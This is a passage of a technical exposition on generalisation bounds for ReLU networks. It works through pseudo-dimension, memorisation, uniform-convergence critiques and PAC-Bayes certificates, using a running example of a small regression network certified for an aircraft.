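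Anthony and Bartlett avoid the loss family and state their bound in terms of the network's own pseudo-dimension. They assume that the outputs and the correct values lie between 0 and 1 and that the loss is the squared error. Their proof uses covers, as in the previous section, but measures the distance between two models by the average difference of their outputs on a sample. If the network family has pseudo-dimension d, a cover with tolerance γ needs at most e(d + 1)(2e/γ)^d members, however large the sample is. The probability that any model in the family has a gap above ε, in either direction, is then at most

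4e(d + 1) · (32e/ε)^d · exp(−ε²n/32)

The exponent contains n/32 where Hoeffding's inequality has 2n, so the same ε requires 64 times as many examples, even ignoring the size of the family. For a linear model with five inputs and outputs clipped to between 0 and 1, d is at most 6. Clipping cannot raise the pseudo-dimension because it never reverses the order of two outputs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the bound requires about 21 million examples for this six-coefficient model.

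### The pseudo-dimension of a ReLU network

For networks with W parameters and L layers, including the output layer, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved an upper and a lower bound. If d(W, L) is the largest VC dimension of any such network, there are constants c and C with

c · W · L · log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · W · L · log W

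when W and L are large enough. Earlier upper bounds for these networks were of order W², or WL log W + WL². The new result shows that depth increases the capacity of a ReLU network even if the number of parameters stays the same. For units that output only one of a few fixed values, the corresponding figure is of order W log W, whatever the depth.

#### Counting sign patterns layer by layer

The proof of the upper bound fixes m inputs and treats the weights as the variables. It then bounds how many patterns of "above" and "not above" the network can produce on these inputs as its weights vary. If there are fewer than 2^m patterns, the network cannot shatter the m inputs.

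A simpler version of the same problem is to count the regions into which straight lines divide a plane. Each region corresponds to one combination of sides, which records which side of each line its points are on. Ten lines could in principle give 1,024 combinations, but they divide the plane into at most 56 regions. The proof uses a general version of this fact, which states that m polynomials of degree at most D in N variables, with N ≤ m, have at most 2(2emD/N)^N combinations of signs.

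In the first hidden layer of the running example, each unit computes a sum that, for a fixed input, is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. The sign of this sum determines whether the ReLU is on (passing the sum) or off (giving zero). Fifty units and m inputs give 50m such polynomials in 300 variables. Their signs divide the space of weights into regions. Within each region, no unit's ReLU switches between on and off for any given input.

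The second layer then becomes tractable. Inside each region, the outputs of the first layer are either zero or polynomials of degree 1, and the second layer multiplies them by its own weights. Its sums are therefore polynomials of degree 2 in the 2,850 weights of the first two layers. Their signs divide each region further, and the argument repeats up to the output. At each layer, the weights of all earlier layers count again:

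| Layer | Units | Parameters up to and including this layer | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 300 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,850 | 2 |
| 3 | 50 | 5,400 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 7,950 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 10,500 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | 13,050 | 6 |
| Output | 1 | 13,101 | 7 |

The total number of patterns is at most the product of the seven counts, so the exponents add. The third column sums to 53,151, about four times the number of parameters. A first-layer weight contributes to the exponent seven times and an output weight only once. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that parameters near the input may increase the capacity more than parameters near the output.

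On a million inputs, the seven counts multiply to about 2^834,500 patterns. This is far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 needed to shatter a million points, so the network cannot shatter them.

The theorem is about the VC dimension, with all thresholds at zero. Bartlett and colleagues extend it to the pseudo-dimension by treating the two dimensions as equal for neural networks, citing the extra-input theorem, although that theorem strictly concerns the enlarged network. The upper bound still holds for the pseudo-dimension because subtracting a fixed threshold from a polynomial changes neither its degree nor its number of variables, so the count stays the same.

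#### A network that stores answers in its digits

The lower bound comes from a network built to shatter as many points as possible. Each point is a pair of positions (j, i). The network has one weight aⱼ for each j, and the i-th binary digit of aⱼ is the answer the network should give for (j, i). The first layer selects aⱼ, and the later layers extract its digits and output the i-th one. Since we can write any digits into the weights, the network can produce every pattern of answers. Bartlett and colleagues extract the digits in blocks instead of one at a time, which gives the logarithm in the lower bound. They also prove that this technique can improve the bound by at most a constant factor.

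Their formula for the size of this network lets us compare it with the running example. With eight layers and 13,101 parameters, the network has 10,751 weights that can store seven digits each, so it shatters 10,751 × 7 = 75,257 points, nearly six times its number of parameters. A pseudo-dimension well above the parameter count is therefore possible, and is not only the result of a loose upper bound.

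However, this network has 10,758 inputs, whereas the running example has five inputs and one layer fewer. The lower bound shows that some network of a given size has a large capacity, but it does not give a figure for any particular architecture. The constants c and C are also unspecified, so "nearly tight" describes how the capacity grows with W and L, not how close the upper bound for one network is to its true pseudo-dimension.

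### The running example in numbers

To get a number, we need the version of the upper bound with explicit constants. For ReLU networks, which have a single breakpoint per unit, it is

d ≤ L + S · log₂( 4eR · log₂(2eR) )

Here S is the sum of the cumulative parameter counts, 53,151, and R is the sum over the layers of the number of units times the degree, which is 50 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) + 7 = 1,057. The calculation then runs as follows:

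- 2eR ≈ 5,746, and its base-2 logarithm is about 12.49.
- 4eR ≈ 11,493, and multiplying by 12.49 gives about 143,500.
- The base-2 logarithm of 143,500 is about 17.13.
- 7 + 53,151 × 17.13 gives d ≤ 910,500, to the nearest hundred.

This is 69 times the number of parameters. Simplifications at the end of the proof account for a little of that factor. If we skip them and directly find the largest m for which the product of the seven counts is at least 2^m, we get about 819,000.

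Both figures concern the network's outputs, whereas Mohri's bound uses the pseudo-dimension of the losses. The same counting method also gives a limit for the clipped squared loss. A loss exceeds t when the output is more than √t above or below the correct value, so the last layer has two polynomials per example instead of one, while the hidden layers stay the same. The step from average loss to yes-or-no questions requires t to vary, but even with t counted as one additional weight, the limit is about 834,000. This is below 910,500, so 910,500 is also a valid limit for the loss family.

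With M = 1, δ = 0.001 and a million examples, the middle term of the bound is

√( 2 × 910,500 × ln(2.718 × 1,000,000 / 910,500) / 1,000,000 ) ≈ 1.41

and the last term adds 0.002. The bound is therefore vacuous. It remains vacuous until there are about 4.9 million examples. With ten million examples it limits the gap to 0.79, with a hundred million to 0.32, and with a billion to 0.12. A gap of 0.01 requires about 246 billion examples. At one example every three seconds, the recorder from the previous section would need more than 23,000 years to collect them. The finer limit of 834,000 lowers the requirement only to about 225 billion.

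The next table compares these results with the earlier ones, again with δ = 0.001. Its last row uses the bound that Anthony and Bartlett state for the network family, with outputs and correct values between 0 and 1.

| Method | Examples for a gap of 0.01 | Gap with a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 34,539 | 0.002 |
| Counting 32-bit weights | 1.45 billion | 0.38 |
| Pseudo-dimension of the losses | 246 billion | 1.41 (vacuous) |
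| Pseudo-dimension of the network | 2.6 trillion | above 1 (vacuous) |

The pseudo-dimension bound requires about 170 times as many examples as the crude count of stored bits it was supposed to improve on. Part of the reason is that the theorem allows weights with unlimited precision. Shattering m points takes at least 2^m different functions, and a network with 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^419,232. Its pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 419,232, less than half of 910,500. Putting this smaller value into the bound still gives 113 billion examples, so most of the difference comes from the step that turns the dimension into a bound on the generalisation gap.

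The bound from counting weights grows with the number of bits used to store each weight, while the pseudo-dimension bound does not. But each weight would need about 5,400 bits before the counting bound required 246 billion examples, as the pseudo-dimension bound does. Ordinary hardware uses far fewer bits per weight, so the simpler counting bound gives the better guarantee for networks that run on it.

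### Would a smaller network help?

A much smaller network has a tighter bound but still needs a very large training set. A network with five inputs, a single hidden layer of ten units and one output has 71 parameters. The explicit formula gives S = 60 + 71 = 131 and R = 12, and the limit on d is about 1,260. With a million examples, the guaranteed gap is at most 0.14. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 requires about 350 million examples, roughly ten thousand times as many as for a fixed model.

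Such a network may also be too small for the task. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) uses the upper bound on the pseudo-dimension to limit how well a network of a given size can approximate some functions, even with the best possible weights. For any ReLU architecture, among the functions of five inputs with values between 0 and 1 that change no faster than a fixed rate, there is one whose average distance from everything the network can compute is at least about (WL)^(−1/5), ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving this minimum error takes about 32 times as large a product of parameters and layers. The number of examples needed for a given gap in the pseudo-dimension bound grows roughly in proportion to the same product.

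## Where the looseness comes from

In the running example, the pseudo-dimension theorem requires 246 billion training examples to guarantee a gap of 0.01. Counting 32-bit weights reduces this to 1.45 billion, whereas a single model fixed in advance needs 34,539. Better proofs could remove some of this difference. The rest is unavoidable because the family contains models whose actual gaps are large, and no valid uniform bound can be smaller than the largest of those gaps. To separate the two parts, we can try to build such models and measure their gaps.

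### The worst model in the family

Suppose that the correct outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the inputs vary continuously within a bounded range. Choose a weighted sum t of the inputs that takes a different value on each training example. Three ReLU units are enough to make a narrow spike, a function of t that equals 1 at a chosen value s and 0 at any distance greater than w from it:

[ max(0, t − s + w) − 2 · max(0, t − s) + max(0, t − s − w) ] / w

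Now take a network that outputs 2 everywhere and add a spike of height yᵢ − 2 at each training example. The new network outputs yᵢ on example i, so its empirical risk is 0. Outside the spikes it still outputs 2, so its error there is at least 1 and its clipped loss is 1. We can bring its risk as close to 1 as we like by narrowing the spikes. If a family contains such networks, its largest gap is essentially 1, and sharper constants cannot make a uniform bound useful.

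In the running example, each hidden layer of 50 units has room for 16 spikes, with two units left over to pass t and the running total to the next layer. The six layers hold 96 spikes, so every uniform bound for this family is vacuous when there are 96 training examples or fewer. The construction does not extend to a million examples, because this network cannot shatter that many points.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any real values at n distinct points with d inputs each. The proof orders the points along one direction and gives each point a unit that switches on just before it. Only the first unit is on at the first point, so we can choose its output weight to give the right value there. Each later unit corrects the value at its own point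 without changing the values at earlier points. For a million examples with five inputs each, this takes 2,000,005 weights.

### Fitting random labels

A family may contain memorising networks that training would never find. Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could find such networks by replacing every label in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, with a random one. They then trained image classifiers on it with the architecture and training settings unchanged. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so nothing a network learns from them can help it classify new images, and its expected test accuracy is 10%.

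The table shows their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals).

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
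| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy.

Images with random labels are still independent draws from a distribution, so any bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must also hold for them. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the small Inception network had a gap of 0.90 on random labels and 0.14 on true labels. Such a bound must therefore be at least about 0.90, more than six times the gap for the network trained on true labels.

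*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiments count against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the family. If that part were simple, the gap between training error and error on new data would be small. Random labels force a high error on new data, so the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero. Explicit regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, does not account for the difference either. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting them.

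All these networks have more parameters than CIFAR10 has training images, with about 33 parameters per image for the small Inception. The running example, when trained on a million examples, has 76 examples per parameter, so these experiments do not establish how large its worst gap is.

### The worst distribution

The pseudo-dimension depends only on the architecture, so the bound is the same whether the operational inputs are varied or nearly identical. Suppose only 1,000 different inputs ever occur, each with one correct output. Any model's gap is then a sum with one term per input. Each term is the model's loss on that input times the difference between the input's true probability and its share of the training set.

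This sum is largest when the loss is 1 on every input that the training set under-represents and 0 on the others. There are 2^1,000 ways to divide the inputs into two such groups. With δ = 0.001, the union bound gives

n = (1,000 · ln 2 + ln 1,000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 3.5 million

examples for a gap of 0.01. This covers every possible regressor on those inputs, however large, while the pseudo-dimension theorem still asks for 246 billion for the running example alone. An engineer can seldom justify such a strong assumption about the inputs, but the example shows how much a bound can lose by allowing for every distribution.

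Rademacher complexity depends on the actual inputs, but Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum for the networks they tested, which would make the bound vacuous.

#### What the lower bound on the pseudo-dimension shows

The network that Bartlett and colleagues built to store answers in the digits of its weights tells us how much of the bound is unavoidable for one architecture. With 13,101 parameters, it can produce any pattern of zeros and ones on 75,257 points. Suppose that inputs come equally often from these points and that a fresh coin toss decides the correct output, 0 or 1, for each example. Any model that outputs only zeros and ones then has a risk of 0.5. In a million examples each point appears about 13 times, and one setting of the weights outputs whichever value came up more often at each point. Its empirical risk is lower than 0.5 by about

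√( 75,257 / (2π × 1,000,000) ) ≈ 0.11

So for this architecture, no uniform bound that holds for every distribution can be much below 0.11 with a million examples. Counting 32-bit weights gives a bound of 0.38 for any network with 13,101 parameters, which is at most three and a half times as large.

This floor does not apply to the running example, which has a different architecture. Repeating the coin-toss calculation with the 96 spikes that we know the running example can hold gives a floor of only 0.004. The running example's largest gap over all distributions is therefore between about 0.004 and 0.38. Neither figure is the gap of the trained network, whose weights need not resemble those of either construction.

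### The range of the loss

Every bound so far assumes that the loss cannot exceed a ceiling M, and the guaranteed gap is proportional to M. A classifier's error count cannot exceed 1 per example, but an error in a distance or a remaining lifetime may have no ceiling. If errors can reach 20 times the tolerance, the squared loss can reach 400 in units of the squared tolerance. To keep the guaranteed gap at 0.01 in those units, an engineer needs 400² = 160,000 times as many examples as with a ceiling of 1, or about 5.5 billion even for a single model fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality therefore has the same problem on held-out data.

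If the loss has no upper limit, a sample cannot bound the average loss without a further assumption. Suppose a fixed regressor has a loss of one billion on one input in a billion and zero on all others. Its risk is 1, but a million random examples have a 99.9% chance of missing that input, in which case the empirical risk is 0. A larger loss on that input would widen the gap between the risk and the empirical risk without changing the chance of missing it.

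The problem is worse for a uniform bound, because unrestricted weights allow unlimited outputs. If a network in the running example has room for one more spike, adding it between two neighbouring training examples does not change the empirical risk. But with plain squared error, the risk grows without limit as the spike gets taller, so the largest gap between the two risks in the family is infinite for any finite training set.

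Clipping removes this infinity by changing the quantity the engineer certifies. If a regressor has an error of 100 on one input in 10,000 and no error otherwise, its mean squared error is 1, but its clipped risk is 0.0001. A small clipped risk still limits how often large errors occur. The clipped loss is 1 whenever the error is 1 or more, so a clipped risk of 0.01 means that at most 1% of inputs have errors of 1 or more.

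Other theories also require some control on large losses. The bound based on training stability in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) has a sampling term proportional to M. An assumption that large errors are rare, such as normally distributed noise, can replace the ceiling, but the data contain few of the extreme errors that would test it.

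### The square-root rate

Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap that shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. That rate is right for a loss that varies widely between examples. A good regressor has a small loss on most examples, and a bound that uses this can shrink as 1/n.

The simplest case is a model that makes no errors on the sample. Count a miss as a loss of 1 whenever the prediction is outside a stated tolerance, and a hit as 0. If a fixed model has a risk above ε, the probability that it has no misses on n independent examples is at most

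(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn)

Setting this equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 691 examples instead of 34,539. The union bound works as before, so K models require (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. With 32-bit weights, the running example needs about 29 million. The recorder that stores one example every three seconds would collect them in less than three years, instead of 138.

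The condition is strict, because the trained network must meet the tolerance on every one of those 29 million examples. Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance of the loss, covers less perfect models. For losses between 0 and 1 the variance is at most the risk, and with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the K models satisfies

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( 2R(f) · ln(K/δ) / n ) + ln(K/δ) / (3n)

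If the network misses the tolerance on 1% of its training examples, a gap of 0.01 takes about 135 million examples. As the error rate rises, the square-root term dominates and the advantage shrinks.

#### Noisy outputs and squared loss

With noisy data, even the best regressor makes errors, so its loss varies between examples. Theorists address this by comparing two models on the same examples, which cancels much of the noise. Let f* be the regressor that outputs the average target value for each input, which minimises expected squared loss. The excess risk of f, R(f) − R(f*), equals the average of (f(X) − f*(X))².

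On one example, the difference between the two losses is

(f − y)² − (f* − y)² = (f − f*) · (f + f* − 2y)

If all outputs and correct values lie between 0 and 1, the second factor lies between −2 and 2. The square of the difference is therefore at most 4(f − f*)², so the variance of the difference is at most four times the excess risk. As f approaches f*, the sampling error in the comparison shrinks.

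Local bounds take the supremum only over models whose excess risk is at most some r, since enough data will rule out the others. For a family of pseudo-dimension d, the sampling error within this smaller set is of order √(rd/n), ignoring logarithms. Solving r = √(rd/n) gives r = d/n. With the logarithm included, the bound is of order d · ln(n/d)/n under suitable conditions, such as f* belonging to the family. Such results are known as fast rates.

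There are two difficulties for certification. A fast rate limits how much worse the trained network is than f*, but an engineer needs a limit on R(f̂) itself, and R(f*) is unknown. The theorems also tend to have large or unspecified constants. As an optimistic estimate, we can set every constant to 1 and ask when

d · ln(en/d) / n = 0.01

With d = 910,500, the answer is about 695 million examples, or 66 years of recording. The table compares the two rates.

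| Family | Examples for 0.01 at the 1/√n rate | Examples for 0.01 at the 1/n rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 34,539 | 691, with no misses |
| Running example, 8-bit weights | 363 million | 7.3 million, with no misses |
| Running example, 32-bit weights | 1.45 billion | 29 million, with no misses |
| Running example, pseudo-dimension | 246 billion | 695 million, constants set to 1 |

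The faster rate cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 50 in the first three rows and about 350 in the last, though the 350 is an estimate, not a guarantee. In every row, covering the whole family still takes at least ten thousand times as many examples as covering one model. If the network can memorise the training set, a local bound cannot exclude the bad models, because a network made of spikes also has zero training error.

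### Keeping only the networks that training produces

Excluding the spike networks and every other model that training would not choose might tighten the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter examine the most favourable version of this idea. They discard a collection of unlucky training sets with total probability at most δ and keep only the networks that training produces from the remaining sets. They then take the largest two-sided gap of any of those networks on any of those sets. No two-sided uniform bound that covers the trained network can be smaller than this gap.

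Their linear classifier, with its few informative coordinates and many noisy ones, shows how even this bound fails. Training takes a single gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label. The classifier's score on an input is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Multiplying the score by the correct label gives a positive result when the classifier is right.

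The informative coordinates contribute 4 to this result on every input. On a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about 32 more, because the weights include that example's own noise. On a new input, they contribute a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), where D is the number of noise coordinates. With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates, the standard deviation is 1:

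| Input | Informative part | Noise part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | about 36, correct |
| New input | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4, almost always correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

The classifier misclassifies about 3 in 100,000 new inputs, but the uniform bound must also cover the equally probable reversed set. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, with enough noise coordinates and δ of at most 1/4, the gap can be below any chosen ε while the best uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. The same argument applies to bounds whose value depends on the network's weights.

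#### The experiment with two spheres

For their neural-network example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to classify points in 1,000 dimensions by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres are centred at the origin and have radii of 1 and 1.1, and the inputs have no separate noise coordinates. The training sets had between 4,096 and 65,536 points, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

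They then moved every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new points follow the same distribution as the old ones, but the network misclassified all of them, even when there were about 60,000. The learned boundary was accurate for random points but bulged around each training point, far enough to include its moved copy on the other sphere.

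The effect depends on the set-up. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network classified every test point and every moved point correctly. The effect also weakens if the training set is too large for the network. Nagarajan and Kolter say they did not rule out uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

#### Bounds that grow with more data

They also calculated several published bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they trained networks one example at a time until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. Each doubling of the training set reduced the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60%, because the weights moved further from their starting values. When they trained in batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell,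 but more slowly than the test error.

In the check closest to regression, which used squared error, the weights again ended up farther from their starting point as the training set grew, while the average squared error on test data fell. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) likewise describes uniform bounds as sometimes behaving perversely as the sample grows.

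### Two replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that a uniform bound can fail for the trained model but propose applying it to a substitute, which they call a surrogate. If Q is the surrogate, the gap of the trained model f̂ splits into three parts:

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(f̂)]

The middle part is the surrogate's generalisation gap, to which the uniform bound applies. The other two are the differences between the surrogate and the trained model in risk and in empirical risk. A surrogate that depends less on the details of the training set fits that set less closely but has a smaller uniform bound.

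They demonstrate this with a classifier whose inputs are strings of bits. It is wrong only on inputs that match a training example with every bit flipped. With 60 bits and 1,000 training examples, its risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, but any uniform bound that covers it is essentially 1. The surrogate averages over classifiers trained after randomly redrawing each training example's label and some of its bits. With 20 redrawn bits, their formula gives a limit of about 0.01 on the expected gap.

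Negrea and colleagues also study a regression problem, linear regression with more coefficients than examples. The fitted model passes through every noisy training value, yet under certain conditions on the inputs its risk approaches that of the best possible predictor. They prove that, for large samples, any uniform bound that covers the fitted model on more than two thirds of training sets must exceed 1.5 times the best predictor's risk. A uniform bound does work for their surrogate, which is the model that training would produce if the training values contained no noise.

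These surrogates help explain why a model generalises, but an engineer could not easily use them for certification. Building the noise-free model requires the noise-free values, and redrawing part of the data requires its distribution. The resulting bounds also apply to the expected gap over all training sets, rather than the gap of the one network the aircraft will carry.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, instead ask why the two-sphere network fails. They analyse infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared error, in which only the output unit has a bias. Apart from the effect of that bias, the output is proportional to the input's distance from the origin. Moving a training point from radius 1 to radius 1.11 therefore increases the output by 11% but does not change its sign, although the correct label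 has changed.

A large enough output bias corrects this failure. In Bachmann and colleagues' formula, accuracy on the moved points depends on a number that increases with the bias and, on average, with the size of the training set. For radii of 1 and 1.11, the network gets all the moved points wrong when this number is below about 9.1 and all of them right when it is above about 10.1. Their approximation for the number approaches about 19.2 as the training set grows, so enough data also removes the failure. They found the same abrupt change when they increased the bias in an ordinary network of width 1,000. They conclude that the failure occurs because only distance from the origin matters in this dataset, and that it does not transfer directly to other datasets.

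This reply weakens the experiment as evidence about neural networks in general, but it doesn't affect the proof for the linear classifier. Negrea and colleagues confirm the failure with their own proofs, one of which is for regression. A two-sided uniform bound can therefore fail even when it covers only well-performing models that training produces. Nobody has shown that this happens for a network like the running example, which has only 13,101 parameters and a million training examples.

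## Bounds that take the trained weights or the training method into account

Counting 32-bit weights gives every network in the running example the same limit on the gap, 0.38 with a million examples, but a bound does not have to treat all models alike. The union bound divides δ equally among the K models, but the same proof works with unequal shares. Suppose that the engineer gives each model f a share p(f) before seeing the data, and that the shares add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

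R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Equal shares of 1/K give the earlier formula with ln K. A network with a share of one in a billion needs only about 138,000 examples for a gap of 0.01 with δ = 0.001, compared with 1.45 billion under equal shares. But the engineer must favour the right network out of 2^419,232 candidates before training. Most sharper bounds rely on favouring a large group of networks in advance, in the hope that training will produce one of them.

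### Norms of the trained weights

One such group is the networks with small weights. The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, let B₁, …, B_L be limits on these norms, and let r be the greatest length of an input vector. A standard argument bounds the Rademacher complexity one layer at a time. For the clipped squared loss, it gives

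R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ 4 · 2^(L−1) · B₁ · … · B_L · r/√n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The factor 4 is the product of the 2 in the Rademacher bound and the maximum slope of the clipped squared loss, which is also 2. Each ReLU layer multiplies this factor by 2, so it is 4 × 2⁶ = 256 for the seven-layer network in the running example.

The product of the norms affects the bound far more than this constant does. ReLU networks are commonly initialised with random weights whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. In the running example, this gives each hidden layer a norm of about 10 and the output layer a norm of about 1.4, so the product is about 1.4 million. With inputs of length at most 1 and a million examples, the bound is about 360,000 before training. If every layer had a norm of 1, the bound would be 0.26, but a typical weight between two hidden layers would be only 0.02. Sharper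 proofs replace the factor 2^(L−1) with one that grows roughly as the square root of the depth, but they keep the product of norms.

The engineer has to fix the limits B₁, …, B_L in advance, but can divide δ among a list of possible limits and use the smallest one that the trained network satisfies. A list of 21 values for the product, each double the one before, adds only ln 21 ≈ 3 to ln(1/δ). The trained weights therefore affect the bound, but only through their size. All networks within the same limits get the same figure, so the bound is still uniform over that group.

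Norm-based bounds apply directly to the deterministic regressor that the aircraft would carry, but they are too loose. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) found that state-of-the-art Rademacher bounds for ReLU networks were vacuous for networks trained on real data, though it notes that this does not rule out useful bounds under similar assumptions. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, several bounds based on weight sizes even grew with the size of the training set.

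A different use of the norms gives much better numbers, but for a different quantity. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, bound the squared error on a given test set by comparing each test example with a similar training example. Suppose that the network fits every training example exactly. Its error on a test example (x̃, ỹ) is then at most the change in its output between x and x̃ plus the difference between y and ỹ, where (x, y) is any training example. If W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and the later layers can stretch distances by at most a factor C ≥ 1, this gives

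test error ≤ C² · average over test examples of [ minimum over training examples of ( |W₁(x̃ − x)| + |ỹ − y| )² ]

On the MNIST digits, the bound agreed with the true test error to within 22% on average. But calculating it requires the correct outputs ỹ, and anyone who has those can calculate the test error directly. The formula therefore helps explain a test error but gives no limit on the risk. The version that doesn't depend on the architecture also works only with at most as many training examples as input dimensions. That allows 784 examples for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, but only five for the running example, which has five inputs.

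### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds apply to a probability distribution over networks rather than a single trained network. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a distribution Q₀ over the weights, called the prior. Training then produces a second distribution Q, called the posterior, and each prediction uses weights newly drawn from Q. Let R(Q) and R̂(Q) be the risk and empirical risk, each averaged over networks drawn from Q.

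For losses between 0 and 1, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, give the following version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + c) + √c )², where c = [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / (2n)

KL(Q‖Q₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to Q₀'s. It is zero if Q = Q₀ and grows as Q concentrates on weights improbable under the prior. If Q₀ gives K networks equal probability and Q selects one of them, the divergence is ln K, the same term as in the union bound. If Q instead spreads evenly over a thousandth of the networks, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. A network surrounded by many others that perform about as well can therefore have a much tighter bound than an isolated one.

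#### Working through the divergence term

In practice, both distributions are usually normal, with independent weights. Suppose that a weight has mean w₀ and standard deviation σ₀ under the prior, and mean w and standard deviation σ under the posterior. Its contribution to the divergence is

½ · [ σ²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(σ²/σ₀²) ] + (w − w₀)² / (2σ₀²)

The part in square brackets grows as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior, and the last term grows as the posterior mean moves away from the prior mean. If the posterior's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's and the mean has moved by σ₀, the weight contributes 1.81 + 0.50 = 2.31. A weight stored as one of 2³² equally likely values would contribute 22.2.

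The table applies this to all 13,101 parameters of the running example, with a million examples, δ = 0.001 and an empirical risk R̂(Q) of 0.01.

| Posterior standard deviation, in units of σ₀ | Movement of the mean, in units of σ₀ | Divergence | Limit on R(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 60,333 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 30,232 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,806 | 0.028 |

Counting 32-bit weights gives a risk bound of 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39, so the bounds in all three rows are much tighter. However, they assume that R̂(Q) stays at 0.01 however much noise the posterior adds. More noise lowers the divergence but usually raises the training error, and only an experiment can show how much noise the running example would tolerate.

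#### Results on handwritten digits

Dziugaite and Roy showed that large networks can tolerate a lot of noise. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights because these do not depend on the data.

| Network | Parameters | Divergence | Bound on error rate | Test error of the randomised classifier |
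|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 0.503 |

The smallest of these three divergences averages 0.011 per parameter, about one two-thousandth of the information in a 32-bit weight. The bound also separates the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels, which a bound based only on architecture cannot do. Even so, the bound of 0.161 is nearly five times the measured test error. Dziugaite and Roy report that bounds from held-out data were consistently around 0.03.

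Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) narrowed the difference considerably in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. They trained networks to classify all ten digits, using an objective that is tighter when errors are rare, and compared random priors with priors learned from part of the training data.

| Network | Prior | Bound on error rate | Test error of the randomised classifier |
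|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | random | 0.3155 | 0.0921 |
| Fully connected | learned | 0.0279 | 0.0202 |
| Convolutional | random | 0.2165 | 0.0513 |
| Convolutional | learned | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |

Learning the prior made the bounds more than ten times smaller. The theorem allows this if the bound is computed on data that were not used to train the prior, which left about 30,000 images for the bound in these experiments. The convolutional network at the centre of the learned prior already had a test error of 0.0104, the same as that of the final randomised classifier. The divergence was only about 0.0001 per image, or roughly 3 in total, so the posterior barely differed from the prior.

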